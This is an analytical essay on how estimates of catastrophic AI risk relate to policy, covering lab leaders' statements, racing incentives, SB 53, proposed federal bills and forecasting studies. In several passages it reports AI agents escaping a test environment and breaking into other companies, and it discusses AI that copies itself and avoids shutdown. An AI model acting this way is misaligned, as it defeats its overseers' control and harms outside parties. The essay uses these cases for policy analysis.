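Some sceptics ask for policies that help even if the risk of catastrophe is negligible. The effect of such a policy on other harms alone must justify its cost. Incident reporting and better cyberdefences may well meet that standard. But suppose a test for signs that an AI is trying to escape human control costs $1 billion a year and does nothing about fraud, bias or cyberattacks. The standard rules out this test at any level of catastrophic risk, even 10%. Applying the standard strictly therefore means treating the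 probability of catastrophe as zero whenever catastrophe is the only reason to act.

The legitimacy argument is their best defence, because it doesn't depend on a hidden estimate of the risk. They can say the risk may well be 10%, but a government still needs evidence its citizens could reasonably accept before it restricts what they do. Someone with a high p(doom) could agree, because this is a claim about political authority. The argument is much more persuasive against a ban on open models, which takes away a freedom many people use, than against a $1 billion testing programme. Governments spend far more than that on defence against attacks whose probability nobody can calculate, and few people consider the spending illegitimate for that reason.

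## Public statements and company leaders: warnings, signatures and what they cost

A signature reveals less about a person's reasons than an essay does, and people who run AI companies can also gain or lose money and reputation through what they say. But anyone can compare their statements with what they later sign and what their companies do.

### Two short statements

Hundreds of people signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding statement. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, tens of thousands of people signed its call for a prohibition on developing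 superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

The 2023 statement includes no budget, rule or deadline, so someone with very little belief in the danger could sign it. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and wrote a few days later that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI was a risk worth taking seriously but not panicking over, while newspapers had reported the signatures as a warning of extinction.

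The prohibition in the 2025 statement would restrict people a great deal. If a catastrophe would cost 100 years of income, and a prohibition costs five years' income and removes half of the danger, the prohibition breaks even when the risk of catastrophe is 5 / (0.5 × 100), or 10%. On those figures, someone who puts the risk at 5% should sign the 2023 sentence and refuse the 2025 one. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed both. Hinton has put the risk of extinction at 10–20%, and Bengio said in 2023 that there was a 20% chance of catastrophe, so both gave estimates at or above the break-even point.

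How much people would give up under the prohibition depends on how soon its conditions could be met. If scientists agreed on a safe method within three years, it would amount to a long pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute team that wrote the proposed international agreement thinks postponement could last decades. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense. Two people could easily sign it while expecting to give up very different amounts.

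A person could also reasonably sign only the 2025 statement. Its preamble mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security before extinction. Someone who fears mass unemployment but thinks extinction impossible would therefore have reason to sign it, but not a sentence about extinction.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed only the 2023 sentence. A low estimate of the risk can't explain this in Amodei's case, because he has given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, about the same as Hinton's range for extinction. One difference between them is that a prohibition would stop much of the work Amodei's company exists to do and would hardly affect Hinton. Amodei's signing only the 2023 sentence could be reputational hedging, in which support disappears once a measure would burden the supporter, but it could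 also reflect a sincere belief that a prohibition would fail because other countries would ignore it.

### High estimates and continued building

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment lead who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

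Four days after the resignation, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), and so did Hassabis.

Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

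Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Economists make the same argument for waiting when better information is on its way. This reasonably explains why he changed his mind about a slowdown, but not why he makes most of it depend on other people's agreement.

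The leaders' oldest reason for building AI is that somebody else would build it anyway. Amodei argues that if his company held back, authoritarian powers could end up controlling AI. Musk has indicated that he takes part because superintelligence would arrive even without him. He also backed the 2023 call for a six-month pause (Dawn, 2026) and incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

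A company may be right that "it would happen anyway", because if one of five companies leaves the race, the other four may well carry on. But if all five leave, progress slows a great deal. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that people inside the companies sometimes show "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI or China, which helps them justify pushing ahead.

Amodei also says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he never thought of building AI as rolling dice with a set probability of disaster, because the danger depends on how people build it. If a careful company lowers the risk from 26% to 25% by taking part, it saves about 80 million lives in expectation, and a 25% estimate is no reason to quit. But its participation could instead make everyone hurry and raise the risk from 24% to 25%, which adds as many expected deaths. A p(doom) of 25% is compatible with either case, and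 the people best placed to judge which one applies have a large financial interest in the answer.

### Wanting a rule and refusing to stop alone

In their July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording. It compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, although both would gain from cooperating.

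A simple example with invented numbers shows how this works. Firms A and B each decide whether to race or slow down. If both race, each earns 10. If both slow down, each earns 8. If only one races, it earns 20 and the other earns nothing. A catastrophe would cost each firm 100, and its probability is 20% if both race, 15% if one does and 5% if neither does. Subtracting the expected loss from the earnings gives these payoffs:

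| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −15, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets −15 | A gets −10, B gets −10 |

If B races, A gets −10 by racing and −15 by slowing down. If B slows down, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing down. So A races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with −10, when a binding rule would have given them 3 each. A therefore has good reason to lobby for the rule and to race until it is in place. A penalty of more than 5 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each, whatever the other does.

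A's behaviour depends on its estimate of the risk, but not smoothly. Suppose the earnings stay the same and all three probabilities rise or fall by the same factor.

| A's estimate of the risk if both race | What A does |
|---|---|
| Below 2.7% | Races and opposes a rule |
| 2.7% to 24% | Races, but wants a rule that binds both firms |
| 24% to 40% | Slows down if it is sure that B will |
| Above 40% | Slows down even if B races |

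A firm that puts the risk at 3% therefore behaves the same as one that puts it at 20%, until someone offers them a rule. A firm that puts the risk between 24% and 40% needs only a reliable way to check on its rival, not a penalty. Outside evaluators would be most useful in that range, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. In the range below 24%, checking isn't enough, because a firm that knows its rival has slowed down still prefers to race.

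The case for the rule can also fail if the rule doesn't cover every firm. If a third firm abroad keeps racing, the risk might fall only to 19% when A and B slow down. Each would then get 8 − 19 = −11, which is worse than the −10 from racing. This is why the companies keep bringing up China, and why a leader could support a global agreement and sincerely oppose a national one.

The example also fits an insincere firm, because a firm that cares nothing about catastrophe can endorse a rule it expects never to come into force. That was a fairly safe expectation in September 2026, since President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Support for a hypothetical rule is therefore weak evidence of what a leader believes, much weaker than what the company does before its rivals have agreed to anything.

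### The antitrust suit

The companies also cite antitrust law as a reason for not coordinating. Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in June, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

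On 18 September four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that the leaders' public statements of 12 September amounted to an agreement among rivals to progress more slowly than they would if they were competing, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July employee statement as an early sign of coordination.

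The suit shows that the legal worry wasn't just an excuse, since somebody acted on it after only six days. It doesn't show that the companies broke the law, because US courts generally want evidence of an actual agreement, and publicly welcoming a rival's essay is much less than that.

The plaintiffs object only to what they call "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. So antitrust law can explain why the companies haven't signed a joint pause, but not why any one of them keeps going at full speed. To justify that, its leader has to use the argument about rivals. An exemption may be hard to get. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate, because they could collude and stifle competition.

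### What each party gave up

Critics have less flattering explanations for the warnings. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios found that many people took it for either a gaffe or deliberate fear marketing. About a quarter of American adults also see such warnings as marketing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Warnings can also protect a leader from blame, since someone who predicted a disaster can say afterwards that nobody listened.

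Critics also suspect that the companies want to write rules that keep competitors out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to established drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug reaches the market. In the two-firm example, suppose a safety rule also excluded newcomers and raised each firm's earnings from 8 to 12. A firm that put the risk at zero would then support the rule, because 12 is more than the 10 it earns from racing.

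Amodei answers, according to Fortune (2026), that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". Whether he is right depends on the details of each proposal. A rule that applies only to the most expensive models is hard to describe as an attack on small firms, but a restriction on releasing open models could well be one. Trump has made nearly the opposite accusation, asking why company leaders would want regulation that would bankrupt them.

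We can judge whether these warnings are reputational hedging by what each person gave up. Coxon gave up his job and Anthropic shares that would have vested two months later, though he had been there only four months and kept his OpenAI shares. He had little to gain from marketing Anthropic after he left, and accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility was unlikely to raise the value of his remaining shares. Hubinger gave up nothing so tangible, but an employee who only wanted to look good would be unlikely to announce that his employer has no plan for its central problem.

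For the companies, the record is mixed:

| Action | Company | Why it counts for more or less |
|---|---|---|
| Paused frontier training, summer 2026 | OpenAI | Followed a serious incident with its own models |
| Dropped a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks | Anthropic | Weakened an earlier commitment |
| Promised permanent access for outside evaluators | Anthropic | Did not wait for rivals |
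| Delayed its next model by at least six weeks | Anthropic | Did not wait for rivals |
| Limits on the rate of progress | All | Depend on an agreement or a law |

OpenAI's pause in training is weak evidence about its leaders' general beliefs. Its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, and Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause. A company has strong reasons to stop training after an incident like that, whatever its chief executive thinks about extinction. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety. Altman later said that this shift would have a cost but be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

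Anthropic's record contains evidence for both sides. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that the company had removed its pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. That pledge would have bound Anthropic whether or not its rivals stopped, and both reputational hedging and the payoff example would predict its removal. But Dawn reports that Anthropic refused to let the US armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or for weapons that act without human control, and that the government put it on a national security blacklist. The refusal was expensive, although it concerned misuse rather than extinction.

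Outside evaluators have already embarrassed Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. METR published these findings in the month when Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, which would be bad timing for a company that cared only about appearances.

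However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions would keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That could be true, but outsiders still have to trust METR's summary. Because much of the acceleration came before Amodei's essay, the finding doesn't show that he broke his word.

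On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and related projects. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the company gave up about half of that lead.

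The delay is therefore a significant sacrifice to competitors but a small slowdown. A company that works at twice its old speed for 46 weeks makes as much progress as it used to make in 92, so it would remain far ahead of its former pace even if it stopped completely for the other six weeks of the year. The actual delay was less than a complete stop, since it affected only one stage of one model's training.

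The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, wrote in September that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was fair at the time but became less so in November. Reputational hedging is still a good explanation for endorsements that commit a company to nothing, such as agreeing with a rival's essay on social media, but a poor one for Coxon's resignation or for a six-week delay that no rival had promised to match. Six weeks is still a modest concession from someone who has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, and only the argument about rivals makes so short a delay consistent with that estimate.

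### The same estimate and different conduct

Coxon and Hubinger publicly agreed about the danger, but one left Anthropic and the other stayed to work on the problem. They disagreed about whether a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it.

People with very different estimates of the risk can also act in much the same way. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Amodei puts the chance at 10–25%. Both run companies that build AI. In 2023 Schneier, who didn't expect extinction at all, signed the same one-sentence statement as Hinton, who had left Google the same month so he could speak freely about the danger.

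The probability people give for an AI catastrophe is a poor guide to what they will do. Some sign warnings even though they think a catastrophe is unlikely, and others keep building the AI they warn about despite giving a high probability. To predict what a company leader will do, it would help more to know what they think rivals would do if the leader's company stopped, and how much they would lose by being wrong about that.

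## Laws and joint proposals that need no agreed probability

Legislators disagree about p(doom) as much as company leaders do, but they can often pass a safety rule without agreeing on it. Regulators in some other dangerous industries do set very strict numerical limits on risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that accepting a 10% chance of extinction would be "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks", and gives the nuclear industry as an example.

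### Risk limits for airliners and reactors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers to show that any failure that would destroy an airliner is "extremely improbable", which its guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from past accident rates. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that about 100 different failures could destroy an airliner, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

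The limit looks less strict over a longer period. An airliner that only just meets it for all 100 failures and flies for 75,000 hours has a 0.75% lifetime chance of crashing because of a system failure. Comparing "one in a billion" with a 5% chance of catastrophe is therefore misleading unless both figures cover the same period.

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a goal that the risk of a reactor accident killing someone who lives nearby outright should be no more than 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents. Americans had about a 1-in-2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal was a risk of no more than about 1 in 2 million a year.

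Extinction would kill everyone, so its whole probability counts towards each person's risk. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 100 times the NRC's goal. Meeting the goal would require a risk below 0.004% by 2100. The college graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million is well below that limit, so people would have to agree on an estimate before they could use even a standard this strict to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

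The aviation limit works because engineers can check whether a design meets it. They run a hydraulic pump for thousands of hours to learn how often it fails. If each of two independent systems has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation requires a known design and failures that don't share a cause. Nobody has a list of all the ways an AI model can fail, and every copy of a model has the same flaws. No AI developer could prove that it met a one-in-a-billion limit, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban.

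Even nuclear reactors have melted down more often than calculated. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Commercial reactors worldwide have had five core meltdowns in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000, although four of the five were outside the United States.

But some rules in these industries don't depend on a probability. Under the FAA's rules, no single failure may destroy an airliner, however unlikely that failure is. The United States also licensed dozens of reactors before the first full study of meltdown risk in 1975. Regulators required each design to withstand a list of specified accidents, and required a containment building in case the design failed.

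### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, regulates advanced AI without giving a probability. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

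- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law's phrase "foreseeable and material" excludes fanciful dangers but sets no minimum probability. The figure of 50 people doesn't come from a risk calculation, and it was 100 in an earlier draft that the Assembly's privacy committee analysed.

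Under the law, a developer's duties depend on computing power and revenue, which are much easier to establish than risk, so they stay the same whatever its chief executive thinks the risk is. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a basic report when it releases the model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A company that also has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

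The companies still have to judge the risk, because each large developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its own response when a model reaches them. The state can penalise a company for breaking its published promises, but not for promising too little.

These duties are fairly cheap. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) cites an estimate that they would cost the state's Department of Justice about $2 million a year. That estimate apparently predates the final amendments, which moved incident reports to another agency. Supporters called the burden minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

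A legislator who considers extinction impossible can still justify SB 53 by the smaller disasters it might prevent. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an event by 2050 would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, which is about 4% a year. At $10 million per life, 50 deaths are equivalent to a loss of $500 million, so the expected loss is at least $20 million a year. If SB 53 prevented a tenth of that, it would be worth $2 million a year, just enough to cover the estimated cost to the Department of Justice. If a typical event killed 1,000 people, the law would be worth $40 million a year. The case is therefore weak if the disasters are all near the minimum size, but fairly strong if some are much larger.

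The legislative record suggests that SB 53 became law partly because it placed a lighter burden on developers. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by the same senator that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have barred the release of models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. He signed SB 53 a year later and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions made to opponents, including dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

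Support also fell as the bill's requirements grew. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the state Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0, then approved the final version by 29 to 8 after the Assembly had added the duty to publish safety frameworks.

A law that demands little enough to attract this much support may not achieve much. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on news reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into other companies, but this would have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased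 catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute is a think tank that generally favours free markets, and its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Four federal proposals

Members of the US Congress have proposed much stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers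 liable for unintended harm their models do to others, and let the regulator limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this last power would in effect allow the government to ban fully automated AI research.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also proposed to ban superintelligence altogether and pause the development of advanced AI.

None of these proposals includes a p(doom), but the break-even rule gives a rough idea of how likely a supporter would have to think a catastrophe is. In the table, a catastrophe costs 100 years of income. The other inputs are invented, except those for the ban, which come from the earlier example of a prohibition.

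| Proposal | Cost, share of a year's income | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| MONITOR Act | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| SAFE AI Act, testing and standards only | 2% | 20% | 0.1% |
| SAFE AI Act, with a tight limit on AI progress | 100% | 30% | 3.3% |
| Ban on superintelligence | 500% | 50% | 10% |

On these figures, a legislator with the superforecasters' 0.38% should support all three bills, as long as the regulator doesn't use the SAFE AI Act to slow AI down much. At the AI researchers' 5%, even a tight limit is worthwhile, but the ban isn't. The SAFE AI Act appears twice because its break-even probability depends on how the regulator uses its powers. Two legislators with the same p(doom) could therefore vote differently on it if they expect the regulator to act differently. All the break-even probabilities would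 be higher if developers abroad carried on, and lower for someone who also wants the measures for other reasons.

None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, was still a discussion draft. The original FRONTIER Act had bipartisan support in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes that version as an attempt to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and the Republican Jay Obernolte, who led the original, hadn't formally joined it.

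In mid-September, senators said they expected no movement on the Senate's AI bills, including Sanders's ban (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full chamber (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

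Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

### Common ground between opposing forecasts

People who disagree about the future of AI can also write proposals together. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slower change. The text came out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

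The text lists 11 points of agreement and gives no estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Both sides say that nobody has solved AI alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to build enough expertise to follow the industry. Both also think secret, very rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous.

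The *AI 2027* forecasters want transparency because they fear that a company will automate its own research and build superintelligence before anyone outside notices. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automated research would lead to superintelligence, but think transparency is useful anyway.

Their policy agreement has held up better than some of their shared predictions. Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but AI systems were solving famous mathematical problems within a year of that prediction's publication. The case for audits never depended on the prediction, so neither side has reason to withdraw its support for them.

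The agreement ends at measures that would require large sacrifices. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect every method of controlling AI except alignment to fail as systems grow more superhuman, which is a reason to stop before that point. Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in the other methods. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasters reject six of the pair's claims, including the claim that society can label some risks "speculative" and give them lower priority. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

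### What would change people's estimates

Two sides that can't agree on a probability might still agree on what evidence would bring them closer. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants spend eight weeks in April and May 2023 looking for such evidence. The researchers used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on a study and try to agree beforehand on what would change their minds.

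The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each group could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

Their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 still changed little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to politicians and the public taking AI more seriously, not to anything the sceptics had said. Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had tried the method reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported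 none, and 41% said it was complicated.

Rosenberg and colleagues had more success in finding questions that matter. From about 250 ideas, they selected several dozen events that might happen by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how high they would consider the long-run risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each participant's estimate of that risk would be if the event didn't happen.

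| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: sceptics / concerned | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not | Concerned group's risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 23% |
| Two AI disasters, the later one deadlier | 0.25% / 5% | 1.3% / 0.1% | 17% / 23% |
| Six-month pause | 3% / 5% | 0.09% / 0.1% | 9% / 22% |
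| Governments require testing before release | 10% / 80% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 21% / 21% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 20% / 24% |

Evidence that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown would raise the sceptics' median estimate of the risk tenfold, but they thought such evidence very unlikely to appear. Anyone with a low estimate has to think it unlikely that they will see evidence that raises it so much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

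The two disasters would alarm the sceptics but lower the concerned group's estimate, perhaps because the concerned group expects visible disasters to provoke regulation. These figures are not robust, since the concerned group's estimate rose to 37% instead when the researchers asked for quicker forecasts on a similar question.

AI has since solved important mathematical problems, though the solutions may not meet the forecasting question's criteria. Neither group had expected such a result to change its estimate much.

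The row on a pause shows that the groups disagree about more than the size of the risk. The median concerned participant would put the risk 13 percentage points lower in a world with a pause, and the median sceptic only 0.01 points lower. These reductions differ by a factor of more than 1,000, while the groups' overall estimates differ by a factor of about 200. Participants probably also treated a pause as a sign that governments were acting on AI in other ways, so not all of the 13 points would come from the pause. The row on testing likewise doesn't show that testing is useless. A law requiring it might reduce the danger, but governments might pass it only after AI had become more alarming.

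Some sceptics also saw little connection between their low estimates and the right policy. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, figures close to the two groups' medians for such an event. This is correct for any measure that is already worth taking at a 1% risk.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for informative questions in a different way. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates, and turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then rated how much they would learn from each answer about whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. On this scale, 100% means an answer is as informative as learning for certain whether it will.

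The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffective response, scored 6.3%. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Only eight forecasters took part, all fairly sceptical, so another group might rank the questions differently. But the ranking suggests that much public forecasting about AI concerns events that wouldn't change sceptics' minds about the danger.

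### Agreement without shared reasons

People can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement. One of his examples is a law protecting endangered species. Some supporters think humans have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope to find new medicines. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy. They argued that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers should work together on policies both groups want, without resolving their deeper disagreement.

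The supporters of California's SB 53 included the state's federation of labour unions, the privacy group Oakland Privacy, the children's advocates at Common Sense Media, and the Existential Risk Observatory. To support the bill together, they didn't need to agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is, or even to have an estimate.

An agreement like this is stable only while each supporter's own reason for it outweighs the drawbacks. Suppose a union values a law at 3 because it protects workers who report dangers, and a group that fears extinction values it at 50. Both will support the law if its drawbacks for each of them amount to 1. If a stricter version raises the drawbacks to 10 and doesn't protect workers any better, the union will drop out. Such agreements therefore tend to cover transparency, testing and incident reporting, and often fail on licensing or a pause.

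*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* tries to extend the approach to a very costly measure, a halt to AI development. It notes that people who don't worry about misaligned AI may still support a halt because of unemployment, misuse or international instability. They may well vote to start one, but supporters with different reasons will want to end it at different times. Someone who wants time for workers to retrain will want it to end when the training schemes are running, while someone who fears superintelligence will want it to last until researchers know how to control one, possibly for decades. To agree on an end date, they would have to resolve the disagreement they had set aside about how likely a catastrophe is.

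### Triggers agreed in advance

One remedy is to agree now on what event should start or end a costly measure. Suppose a pause costs 5% of a year's income and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe, which would again cost 100 years of income. The pause breaks even when the risk is 0.05 / (0.1 × 100), or 0.5%. In Rosenberg and colleagues' figures, the median sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, and so should oppose the pause today. The same sceptic would raise that estimate to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, and should then support the pause.

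The sceptic can therefore vote now for a law that starts the pause only after such a finding. Since they give the finding a 1% chance, they expect the law to cost only 0.05% of a year's income. The concerned group gets a pause in one of the situations it fears most, but this is less than it wants. Without the finding, its estimate would still be about 23%, which is high enough for it to want a pause.

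The main objection is that people will dispute whether the trigger has been reached. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants may have imagined different events when they read the same question. If asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person might picture a system defying governments, while a sceptic might picture an incident that only technically qualifies. OpenAI's 2026 incident could cause such a dispute. Some people see agents that escape a test environment and break into other companies as out of control, while others see them as software that somebody failed to secure.

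More precise wording would help. One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions counts an AI system as having disempowered people if, among other possibilities, it freezes assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. That leaves much less to argue about, but a year is a long time to wait, and the most informative question requires large-scale deaths. Early warning signs are usually ambiguous, so a trigger that is hard to dispute will often come too late.

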